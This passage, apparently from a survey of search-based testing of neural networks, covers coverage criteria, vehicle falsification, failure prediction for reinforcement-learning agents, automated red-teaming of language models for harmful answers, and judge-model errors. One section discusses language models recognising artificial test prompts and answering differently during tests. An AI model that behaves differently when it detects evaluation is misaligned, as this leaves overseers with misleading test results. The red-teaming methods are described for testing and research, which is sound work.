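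*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that high-coverage tools found faults because they searched for adversarial pictures, which are altered to fool the network, and not because of their coverage. According to Guo and colleagues, it also found no significant correlation between coverage and error rates on natural pictures. Yan, Tao and colleagues compared a coverage-guided tool with a gradient attack in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). When Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to more networks and datasets, the gradient attacks found more errors. Retraining a network on pictures from one kind of tool did not fix the errors that the other kind found.

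Defenders of coverage have replied that the early measures were too crude. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), a measure with no threshold. It calculates how widely each neuron's outputs spread and how the neurons in a layer vary together, then adds up the results for all layers. In their experiments, NLC outperformed the older measures.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that adding pictures to a test set can lower its NLC score. For a single neuron, NLC equals the variance of its outputs. If two pictures give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two pictures with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had ignored any picture that lowers the score, but this makes the final score depend on the order of the pictures. A tool that runs the pictures with outputs of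 5 and −5 first keeps all four and ends at 62.5, while a tool that runs them last ignores them and ends at 100.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling real test sets 20 times. The lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest for the same pictures. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the rest of the network had little effect on the score.

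They nevertheless reject the idea that coverage should rise and fall with the number of faults found. A test set of only adversarial pictures might reveal many faults but leave most ordinary situations untested. They recommend judging a coverage measure by whether it responds to many kinds of real or deliberately inserted faults, or by whether it helps a test generator find useful failures. This is a fair objection to studies that count only successful attacks, but evidence that coverage improves testing is still missing.

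The survey by Guo and colleagues reports a few more favourable results. Neuron coverage tends to rise with the number of different classes in a test set, such as cars, dogs and ships, so a low value can reveal that a set is too uniform. Surprise coverage, which measures how far a picture's activity differs from the activity on training pictures, correlated with error detection in a study that kept the test sets the same size. But it hardly changed with the number of classes, so neither measure worked well for both checking variety and tracking error detection.

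A tester who has many unlabelled pictures but can label only a few can choose them by coverage or, as in active learning, choose those on which the network is least certain. Two studies in the survey found that choosing by uncertainty works better than choosing by coverage, but a third found that one form of surprise coverage did better than uncertainty.

Guo and colleagues conclude that raising coverage does not necessarily improve error detection, and that its value as a sign of thorough testing has come under "serious scrutiny". They add that researchers have rarely isolated what coverage guidance contributes to a test generator. On this evidence, an engineer who can compute gradients will usually find failures faster with an attack. Measuring coverage may help reveal a gap in a test set, but high coverage is poor evidence that the network is safe.

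### Invalid pictures and changed labels

A generated picture can also fail a test unfairly. Riccio and Tonella define a valid picture as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task. This differs from realism, since people may recognise a dog in a picture that looks obviously edited. It also differs from keeping the original label. Suppose a tool alters a handwritten 4, still expects the answer 4, and the network answers 9:

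| What people see in the altered picture | Tool's verdict | Correct interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 with some faint noise | Failure | The network made a mistake |
| A clear 9 | Failure | The picture is valid, but its label has changed and the network is right |
| An unreadable shape | Failure | The picture is invalid and the result means nothing |

Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on three classification tasks. They used two automated validators and asked 220 people to judge pictures. The automated validators accepted 84% of the generated pictures as valid. Some valid pictures did not keep their expected label, so the share of useful failures was lower than 84%.

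Both validators use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the picture from them. The autoencoder learns from the same pictures as the network under test, so it reconstructs similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects a picture if the reconstruction is too poor. In one of the two tools, the tester chooses what share of genuine pictures the validator may wrongly reject, such as 1%, and the tool uses that share to set the limit on reconstruction error.

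The validators agreed with people 78% of the time. They had difficulty with complex pictures, and with simple pictures that looked different from the training data but that people could still recognise. The second kind of mistake is a serious drawback for a tester, because networks often fail on unusual but recognisable pictures, so a strict validator could throw away the best tests.

### Searching for meaningful changes

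A tester can restrict the search to changes that are likely to produce good pictures, rather than filter out bad ones afterwards. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise, so a search that changes pixels directly can easily stop producing meaningful pictures. Making only tiny changes may avoid this, but it keeps the search close to its seeds. Riccio and Tonella add that such changes mostly resemble an attacker's work and rarely occur in normal use, except when a camera malfunctions.

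A generative model offers a smaller space to search. A variational autoencoder turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, so a tool can create new pictures by changing the vector. Sinvad, one of the five generators, adds a random value to one number in the vector at a time. Its search favors changes that make a wrong answer more likely or that produce unfamiliar activity in the network under test.

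The new picture can differ greatly from the seed and still look realistic. But it can show only what the generative model has learned to generate, so a model trained without pictures of snow is unlikely to produce a snowy road. The correct label can also change, because moving through the latent space may gradually turn a 4 into a 9.

DeepJanus, another generator, searches a set of features chosen by a person. For handwritten digits, it represents each digit as a curve with control points, moves the points, and converts the curve back to pixels. It looks for digits at the frontier between correct and wrong answers, and favours variety among them. With suitable limits on the points, the results still look like handwriting. Someone must first build a good model of the subject, which is much easier for a digit than for a busy street.

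A simulator or an image renderer also works from features, such as the position of each car. It has the added advantage that the tester, who placed the cars in the scene, knows the label of every picture.

### Which mistakes can cause a collision?

Even a mistake on a valid, correctly labelled picture may not affect the vehicle, as the emergency brake in the first section showed. Dreossi and colleagues therefore divided the search into two smaller ones, a method they call compositional falsification. One search covers the vehicle's speed and distance without any pictures, and the other covers only pictures.

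The first search produces the rough map from the first section by simulating the brake with one imaginary network that is always right and one that is always wrong. Each combination of speed and distance falls into one of three groups:

| With perfect network | With always-wrong network | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The network's mistakes can't cause a collision |
| Collision | Collision | Recognising the car doesn't prevent the collision |
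| Safe | Collision | The network decides the outcome |

The last group is the region of uncertainty, and the tool then searches only this region for pictures that the network misclassifies. Combinations in the second group are already counterexamples, but the brake or the physics causes them, so training the network better would not remove them.

This division assumes that a network which is sometimes right can't do worse than one that is always wrong. The assumption is reasonable if recognising the car can only make the vehicle brake earlier. It could fail for a controller that releases the brake each time the network stops detecting the car, because a network that alternates between right and wrong answers might then cause behaviour that occurs in neither simulation.

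The second search needs a small set of pictures to explore. Dreossi and colleagues used pictures of one car on a single desert road and described each with three numbers between 0 and 1: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested two networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained to classify general photographs from the ImageNet collection.

For each network, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures from evenly spread combinations of the three numbers and recorded whether the network recognised the car. They interpolated between the results to build a surrogate model of the network, which is a map of where it fails. On 300 further pictures chosen at random, the map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results 8.7% of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time.

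AlexNet usually recognised cars that were clearly on one side of the road but often missed those in the middle. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training data may have contained too few pictures of cars there. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes overall, but testing it on evenly spaced samples revealed a single failure surrounded by correct answers.

The last step connects the two searches. The region of uncertainty included a starting speed of 25 mph combined with a distance of 40 metres, which corresponds to 0.2 on the picture's distance scale. At a brightness of 0.2, the map for AlexNet showed failures when the car's sideways position was between 0.4 and 0.5. Dreossi and colleagues therefore ran the complete simulation with a dark picture of a car in the middle, which produced the collision described in the first section.

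They checked several other combinations in the same way. The robustness score in the table is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run, so a negative score means the simulated vehicle drove into the other car.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Picture | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Dark, car in the middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Dark, car in the middle | −23.86 |
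| 31 mph | 56 m | Dark, car in the middle | −24.38 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Dark, car at the right edge | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Dark, car at the left edge | 12.41 |

AlexNet recognised the car in the last two pictures. Three other candidates proved harmless, with scores between 7 and 10: 24 mph from 35 metres, 25 mph from 45 metres and 28 mph from 50 metres.

None of the reported scores lies between −23 and 7, so the outcome seems to switch abruptly when the network misses the car. The robustness score alone might therefore give a search little warning before a failure. The map of the network helps because it shows where to expect the switch.

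Inception-v3's isolated mistake shows why the first search is worth doing. As the first section explained, the mistake was harmless because the car was so close that the brake relied on radar. A test of the network alone would have counted it as an ordinary failure, and engineers might have spent time and training data on a correction this brake didn't need.

Dreossi and colleagues also tested a second brake, in a driving simulator built on a game engine. Its network had to recognise cows on the road. They had trained it on 80% of 1,000 road pictures, and it classified 95% of the rest correctly. This time they varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. They found a cluster of failures and one isolated failure, without first using the two imaginary networks. When they ran simulations with the misclassified pictures, most ended in a collision with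 the cow.

These experiments show that the method can find failures of the whole system, but not how efficiently, because Dreossi and colleagues did not compare it with random testing. A random search over the same three picture features might also have found dark pictures with a car in the middle quite quickly. Much of the reduction in search effort probably came from replacing 1.8 million pixel values with three numbers, which any method could do.

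The simplification also limits what the tests can find. A search over position, distance and brightness will never produce a car half hidden behind a lorry, or a wet road that reflects headlights. A tester can add such features, but has to think of them first, and each one enlarges the search space. For the first braking system, Dreossi and colleagues also had to define by hand how distance in the vehicle model corresponds to distance in the picture. A full simulator can provide this link automatically.

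Dividing the work between the two searches is harder for real vehicles. Many combine cameras, radar and laser scanners, often with further learned components that merge the results. With three learned components, testing every combination of perfect and always-wrong versions would take eight sets of simulations instead of two. One sensor may also compensate for another, so a mistake by the camera network might matter only when the radar fails at the same time.

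## How are learned agents and language models tested this way?

In a reinforcement-learning agent, a network that has learned by trial and error chooses the actions, whereas the vision networks in the previous section mostly identify what is in a camera image and leave the decisions to other software. Each test is an episode, which runs from a starting condition until the agent finishes, fails or runs out of time. The simulator usually shows whether the agent failed, so the oracle is simple. But a well-trained agent may fail so rarely that a guided method has almost no failures to learn from.

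### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls from the finished agent to train a network to predict them would take more episodes than training the agent did.

Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the training log records the starting conditions from which they fell. Uesato and colleagues used this log to train a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To choose a test, their method draws many starting conditions from the usual distribution and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability. It repeats this with new draws until the agent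 fails. Without new draws, a single bad prediction could make the method run the same harmless test repeatedly.

The predicted failure probabilities can be far too high for the finished agent, as long as their order is right. Suppose an early version fails 40% of the time from one position and 4% from another, while the finished agent fails 0.04% and 0.004% of the time. A predictor that has learned only the early version's failure rates still picks the position where the finished agent fails more often. The method stops working if the finished agent fails in situations where the earlier versions did not.

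The second task was to drive a simulated car around a track without hitting a wall. The table gives the median results for five agents per task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
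| Time to first failure, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Reduction in time | 27 times | 61 times |

The reduction in time is much smaller because training the predictor takes 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. The predictor needs to be trained only once per agent, however many failures the tester wants to find.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, still far fewer than random testing needed. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every condition on the list, so replaying them found no failures in that agent.

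They treated failure as a yes-or-no result, so they did not compare the predictor with a search guided by a continuous score. But the humanoid's lowest head height in each episode could have served as a score, because the humanoid counts as fallen when its head drops below a set height.

### Searching for worse starting conditions

The failure predictor is a surrogate model, so a search algorithm can use it to create new starting conditions instead of choosing among random ones. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) does this with a tool called Indago. Indago changes a starting condition step by step to raise the predicted probability of failure, and runs the agent only on the result. The best versions start from failures in the training log, calculate which parts of the starting condition affect the prediction most, and change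 those first.

Biagiola and Tonella tested three agents, one that parks a car, one that makes a humanoid walk, and one that drives a car along a track using camera images. Each method generated 100 tests, and the table shows the average number that made the agent fail.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing among random conditions, as Uesato and colleagues did | 13 | 1 | 5 |
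| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

These improvements are much smaller than a factor of 3,100, partly because the agents were easier to break. When random testing finds one failure in 100 tests, no method can do more than 100 times better. The training logs also contained only about 200 to 270 failures per agent after Biagiola and Tonella removed the earliest 30% of the episodes, when the agent was still acting almost at random.

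Replaying the failures from training found 31 failures on the parking task, more than either version of Indago, and 13 on the driving task. This method needs no surrogate and no search, so it is worth trying first.

Replay is less useful when the log contains few failures. Biagiola and Tonella also trained agents on simpler tasks, which left only 17 recorded failures for parking and 13 for driving. They then trained the surrogate on how close each episode came to failing, using measures such as the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. In 100 tests, this version found 12 failures for the humanoid and 10 for driving, compared with three each for the surrogate trained on pass or fail. Both versions found three failures for parking.

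A search that makes conditions harder might produce tasks that no agent could complete. To check this, Biagiola and Tonella continued to train the agents on the failing conditions. The agents learned to handle all of them, so the failures were real weaknesses.

### Predicting the whole episode

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the surrogate with a world model, a network that predicts step by step what happens next. Indago's surrogate learns only from the starting condition and outcome of each episode, while the world model also learns from everything in between, including what the agent observed and did. Given a new starting condition, DreamTest generates several imagined episodes without running the simulator or the agent.

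At each step of an imagined episode, the model predicts how likely the episode is to end there and how likely that ending is to be a failure. Suppose a parking episode has a 30% chance of ending at step 20, with a 90% chance of failure such as a collision, and a 70% chance of ending at step 40, with a 10% chance of failure. Its score is the overall predicted chance of failure, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. DreamTest averages this score over the imagined episodes and uses the average to rank starting conditions.

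Xu and colleagues used versions of the same three tasks and found two problems with earlier evaluations. First, some labels in the training logs were out of date because the agent kept learning after it had failed. When they reran the parking conditions with the finished agent, it passed about 60% of those recorded as failures. Second, searches that start from known failures can return them unchanged. With DreamTest and a genetic algorithm on the driving task, 33 of about 37 failures per run were exact copies of failures in the log. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only new failures.

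| New failures in 50 simulator runs | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, best search algorithm | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other surrogate and search algorithm | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random testing | 0.5 | At most 4 | Fewer than 1 |

The first two rows use the average prediction of ten separately trained models. DreamTest's lead over the other surrogates was statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the trained world model but predicted failure directly from the starting condition, without using the model to imagine the episode. Predictions became much worse for driving and somewhat worse for parking, but hardly changed for the humanoid. This suggests that imagining the episode adds little for the humanoid because whether it falls depends largely on its starting position.

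The comparison with random testing is doubtful for driving. The finished driving agent failed 12.8% of the time under conditions from the log, so 50 similar random tests should produce about six failures rather than fewer than one. For parking and the humanoid, the same calculation roughly matches the results of random testing. The random driving tests probably came from an easier distribution than the log.

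No search algorithm was best for all three agents. Hill climbing found the most failures for parking, while ranking 3,000 random conditions worked best for driving. Each world model takes 20 minutes to an hour to train, and the best results needed ten. DreamTest is therefore most useful when each run is expensive, as with a physical robot.

### Searching through text

A language model's input is text, which has no natural scale along which a search can move. Changing one letter may not affect the meaning, while adding "not" can reverse it. Testers therefore search through a representation of the text, such as the slots in a template, a list of features or an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A second language model can also propose the tests, as GLLMPro does for simulated vehicles.

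A simulator can't show whether a language model's answer is rude, dangerous or irrelevant, so the oracle is usually a judge model, which is a classifier or language model that scores each answer.

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) applied active learning to red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The method first sends the model under test a random sample of prompts from a fixed pool. A classifier scores how harmful each answer is. The method then fits a Gaussian process to the scores and uses it to choose the next batch of prompts, repeating this process until it reaches its query limit.

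The method subtracts a penalty from a prompt's predicted score for words and phrases it shares with failures already found. Choosing prompts by predicted score alone would produce many versions of one failure. Suppose one prompt has a predicted score of 0.70 and an overlap of 0.8, while another has a predicted score of 0.65 and an overlap of 0.2. If the penalty is 0.05 times the overlap, the first prompt ranks higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. If it is 0.1 times the overlap, the second ranks higher, by 0.63 to 0.62. The full rule also takes uncertainty into account. The method raises the penalty when the failures found so far become too similar and lowers it when they are more varied than the tester requires.

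The method saves queries to the model under test, but it can find only failures that some prompt in the pool triggers.

AdaTest, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2022, generates new tests instead of choosing them from a fixed pool. A person starts with a few tests on one topic. For a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, the topic might be sentences that contain a negation. A language model writes similar tests, and the tool runs them and shows the most likely failures first. The person keeps the tests that reveal real mistakes, and these become examples for the next round. Ribeiro and Lundberg reported that people found five to ten times as many bugs with AdaTest as with existing approaches. Relying on a person to judge the outputs avoids the errors of a judge model but limits the number of tests.

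Developers now automate more of this testing. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one language model, the auditor, to hold whole conversations with the model under test. The auditor plays the user, simulates the results of any tool calls, and adapts each message to the previous answers. A judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic has used such audits for its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

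### Evolving requests from features

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, describe a tool that searches a list of features with a genetic algorithm. One system they tested is a car assistant from BMW that recommends places to visit. STELLAR tests it in the following steps:

1. It picks a value for each feature. Some features describe the content, such as the type of venue and its rating. Others describe the style, such as politeness or slang, or add a disturbance, such as a missing word or a filler like "hm".
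2. Fixed rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a type of food for a car repair shop.
3. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes a short request with these features.
4. The assistant answers, and the tool scores the answer.
5. The genetic algorithm recombines and changes the features of the tests with the worst answers, and the tool returns to step 2.

The algorithm edits only the features behind a sentence, never the sentence itself. The assistant's 13 features have about 11.7 million combinations, which is too many to test one by one.

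The assistant's answer gets two scores. GPT-4o mini, this time as the judge, rates whether the answer is relevant, brief and helpful about what to do next. A formula compares the recommended place with the request, giving the type of venue twice the weight of any other feature. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

That threshold can miss an obvious mistake. Sorokin and colleagues give a Chinese restaurant offered instead of an Italian one as an example of a failure. But suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant with a rating of 4, and the assistant recommends a Chinese one with that rating. The matching venue type has a weight of 2, and the matching rating has a weight of 1. Even if the wrong cuisine scores zero, the weighted average is 3 out of 4, or 0.75, so the recommendation passes the second check.

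Sorokin and colleagues also tested a similar assistant built on public data, and six language models that should refuse harmful requests. They compared STELLAR with random testing and with combinatorial testing, which tries to cover every combination of values for any four features. For harmful requests, they also compared it with ASTRAL, an earlier tool that tries to cover its features systematically. Each method had two hours for harmful requests and three for the assistants.

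STELLAR found the most failures in every case. For harmful requests, 27% of its tests on GPT-5-chat and 80% on the much smaller Mistral 7B counted as failures. On average, its failure rate was 2.2 times that of the best alternative for harmful requests and 2.5 times for the car assistants. ASTRAL beat both random and combinatorial testing on only two of the six models, so systematic coverage of the features helped little.

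### When the judge is wrong

These failure counts are only as reliable as the judge. Sorokin and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a judge on 1,000 questions and answers that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it detects), was 0.79. If both were 79%, about one alarm in five would be false. For the car assistants, ten people from BMW rated 30 answers, and the judge's F1 score against their majority verdict was 0.71. The raters often disagreed about whether an answer was too long, so part of the judge's disagreement with the majority may be due to the question rather than the judge.

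The same judge becomes less useful as the system under test improves. Suppose it detects 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are bad, it flags 240 bad answers and 70 good ones. If only 20 are bad, it flags 16 bad answers and 98 good ones.

Guided testing can make this worse, because it searches for answers that the judge scores badly, whether or not they are bad. In the tests with harmful requests, GPT-4o mini gave the score that guided the search and then, with a different prompt, decided which tests had failed. It may therefore misjudge the same answer both times. The 1,000 labelled examples cannot show how often this happens, because they came from an existing collection rather than from the search. DreamTest avoids the problem by running every selected test in the simulator.

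The language model that writes the requests can make mistakes too. Two experts reviewed 50 of its requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. If a request should mention a minimum rating but leaves it out, the formula may still penalise the assistant for ignoring it. A person can check a random sample of the failures reported by each method. If 60 of 100 are real, the tester can reduce that method's total to about 60% of the reported number. Each method needs its own sample because a guided search may collect more false failures than random testing.

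### Counting one failure many times

A search that finds one weakness can produce hundreds of requests that exploit it. STELLAR removes a request if the cosine similarity between its embedding and another request's is above 0.8, where 1 means that both embeddings point in the same direction. This filters out repeated wording, but it may keep very different requests that fail for the same reason and remove similar ones that fail for different reasons.

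Sorokin and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures from all methods into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. These are the results for harmful requests:

| Model under test | Clusters reached by STELLAR | Clusters reached by random testing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86% | 91% |
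| GPT-4o | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5-chat | 98% | 96% |

Random testing reached more clusters than STELLAR on four of the six models, although it found fewer failures. Sorokin and colleagues point out that these were mostly weaker models, where failures are easy to find. STELLAR did slightly better on GPT-5-chat, the hardest model to break. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but a developer who wants to find different problems in a weak model may do just as well with random tests.

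*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) presents STELLAR-D, a successor to STELLAR that rewards variety directly. STELLAR-D keeps an archive of earlier failures and has a second goal of finding failures unlike them. At intervals, it also replaces tests that did not fail with new ones. It either draws these at random or draws several candidates for each place and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

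Across more than a million tests, every guided version found substantially more failures than random and combinatorial testing in nearly all configurations. The versions that reward variety found fewer failures than the original search but more kinds of failure, and keeping the furthest candidate gave the best balance between the two. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because it sampled the same number of failures from each method before counting clusters.

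With agents too, a search that finds more failures may not find more varied ones. On Indago's driving task, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures and hill climbing only 11. But when Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures by the path the car took, most of those from the genetic algorithm followed very similar paths, while those from hill climbing were spread much more evenly. The number of clusters a method reaches also depends on how finely the tester divides the failures, so Xu and colleagues repeated their count with the failures divided into every number of clusters from 2 to 40. DreamTest usually reached the most, although less accurate surrogates did better on the driving task with a genetic algorithm. They add that a cluster is only a stand-in for a distinct fault, because different behaviour can have the same cause.

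### When a model recognises a test

A language model may notice that a request is artificial. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked language models which came from tests. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may do better.

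If a model recognizes that it is being tested and answers differently as a result, the results are distorted. A model that is more careful during tests will pass some that it would fail in real use. A model can also fail tests that it would pass in real use, if it goes along with an obviously invented scenario because nobody could be harmed.

A guided search keeps the requests that cause failures, so its direction depends on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. If the model is more careful, the search tends to move towards requests that look real, which is what a tester wants. If the model is less careful, the search moves towards the most artificial requests, and the failures it finds may never occur in use.

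STELLAR instructs its generator to sound human and gives it example requests to imitate. Experts reviewed the generated requests for validity, which doesn't show whether a model could tell them from a driver's own words. A tester can check this by mixing generated requests with real ones and asking the model under test to separate them. If it can't, the test results are less likely to be explained by the model recognizing generated requests. A tester whose model can separate them still has to find out whether this changes its answers, for example by rewriting the requests that caused failures in a more natural style and running them again.

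## How many tests does guided search save compared with random testing?

In the studies described so far, the saving ranges from nothing to a factor of 3,100, for the simulated humanoid. Much of that range comes from differences between the systems tested, since guided search can save little when random tests already find failures often. The rest comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

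### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods should have the same budget, choose from the same permitted tests and use the same oracle. Researchers often set the budget as a number of simulations, but this favours methods that spend a long time computing between tests. For example, the humanoid's factor of 3,100 falls to 61 when measured in computing time. The budget should also include tuning. Someone who tries ten settings of a search on the system under test and reports only the best one may have run ten times as many tests as the results show.

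One run of each method shows very little about how many tests guided search saves, because luck has a large effect on when the first failure appears. Suppose 1% of random tests fail. Random testing then needs 100 tests on average to find a failure, but about one run in ten finds one within ten tests, and another one in ten needs more than 229. A researcher who ran random testing twice could see one run take twenty times as many tests as the other.

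Repeated runs and a statistical test guard against this. Suppose each method gets ten runs and random testing succeeds in all ten. If the other method succeeds in five, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 3% that two equally good methods would differ at least this much by chance. If it succeeds in six, the probability is about 9%, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference. Ten runs per method can therefore reveal only large differences in success rate.

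A comparison that counts failures should count those with the same cause only once. On four of the six language models in the previous section, STELLAR found more failures than random testing but fewer kinds of failure.

### The falsification contests

ARCH-COMP meets several of these conditions. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per trial, and the organisers also publish results for uniform random testing. If their software supports the model, they rerun the reported inputs to check that these violate the requirement. In the 2025 contest, Khandait and colleagues added five artificial models because the field had too few benchmarks.

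The table shows results for four requirements from the 2026 contest, with input signals in a fixed format. Results for free-form signals are harder to compare, because two tools supported only the fixed format and their free-form entries are copies of their fixed-format results. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, followed in brackets by the average number of simulations in those trials.

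| Requirement | Random testing | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| The car stays in third gear for 2.5 seconds after entering it | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000, the car stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
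| A pacemaker delivers 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds | 6 (576) | 7 (784) | 10 (130) | no entry | 0 | 10 (4.8) |

On the first requirement, random testing found no violation in ten trials totalling 15,000 simulations. By the 3/n rule from the first section, the chance that a random test violates the requirement is below 1 in 5,000, with 95% confidence. CRLFal needed 31 simulations on average to find a violation, at least 160 times fewer than random testing would need. It uses reinforcement learning to build the input step by step and rewards each step for its contribution to a violation.

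GLLMPro, the tool that uses a language model, broke the limit with its first simulation in every trial, before it had any results to learn from. The wording of the requirement was apparently enough to produce a failing test, although this public benchmark may also have been in the model's training data. An engineer who read the requirement would probably start with full throttle and no braking too, so a few obvious handwritten tests would be a useful second baseline and take almost no effort to write.

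Random testing breaks the third-gear requirement within one or two simulations, so guided search has nothing to save there. FlexiFal, which first collects data to fit a decision tree as its surrogate, used 75 simulations on the same requirement. On the third row, ARIsTEO succeeded four times and random testing ten, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. ARIsTEO searches a simple linear surrogate, which probably represents the gearbox badly and directs the search to the wrong inputs.

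Excluding the artificial models, the fixed-format results cover 24 requirements. Random testing found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of them and in no trials for five. For one of those five, which concerns the steam condenser with a neural-network controller, no other tool found a violation either.

Another of the five looks like a difference in set-up rather than a hard problem. It requires an engine's fuel mixture to settle quickly after the throttle jumps between a low and a high value. About half of random signals in the contest's format contain such a jump, and ForeSee found a violation after only 2.5 simulations on average. Random testing should also have found one quickly, unless its signals differed from those of the other tools.

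The averages also leave out failed trials, which can make a method look more efficient than it is. In a model of five cars driving in a line, one requirement sets a minimum gap between neighbouring cars. ATheNA found a violation in three trials and random testing in six. In those successful trials, ATheNA needed an average of 47 simulations, about an eighth of the 397 that random testing needed. If each failed trial counts as 1,500 simulations, however, ATheNA used about 3,500 simulations per violation and random testing about 1,400.

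The budgets were not quite equal either. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations per trial, while Ψ-TaLiRo's main search shared 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements. ARIsTEO's runs on its surrogate do not count as simulations. Teams used their own computers, and the 2026 report does not compare total computing times.

The figures also exclude human work. ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered the models and then wrote a scoring function for every requirement. FlexiFal's team chose the size of the initial dataset by trial and error, looking for the smallest one that still led to a violation. Khandait and colleagues conclude that "no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others".

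### MORLOT and its replication

Even a comparison with equal time, repeated runs and a statistical test can go wrong if the oracle treats the two methods differently. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) used the CARLA driving simulator to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car using a camera and a laser scanner.

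The MORLOT method makes one small change to the surroundings at each step while the car is driving, such as opening the throttle of the vehicle ahead by a tenth, speeding up a pedestrian or thickening the fog. It uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. MORLOT has a separate table for each of six requirements, which include staying in lane, obeying traffic lights and avoiding collisions.

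Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random changes and with two evolutionary search algorithms on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. They ran each method ten times per route, for four hours each time, and counted how many of the six requirements each run violated.

MORLOT did significantly better than random testing on every route. If one run of each is picked at random, the chance that MORLOT's is better is between 91% and 99%, counting ties as half. Neither evolutionary algorithm beat random testing, and one did significantly worse on the right turn. Only MORLOT made TransFuser hit another vehicle or violate a traffic light.

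Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and found that the random tester had caused collisions that the software did not count. By default, a setting in the published code, at first undocumented, made it report a collision for random testing only if the distance between two objects reached zero. In most collisions, the simulator's sensors registered contact while the reported distance was still slightly above zero. MORLOT's code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor registered contact, so it counted these collisions.

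With the setting corrected, Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times per route for four hours. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, collisions measured alike | Random testing, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The default setting had hidden every collision between TransFuser and the vehicle ahead. With these collisions counted, MORLOT and random testing no longer differed significantly in how many requirements they violated or how quickly. On the left turn, for example, random testing caused 9.2 of these collisions per run and MORLOT caused 9.6. With the default setting, the replication matched the original results, so the statistical test had correctly detected a difference that the setting had produced.

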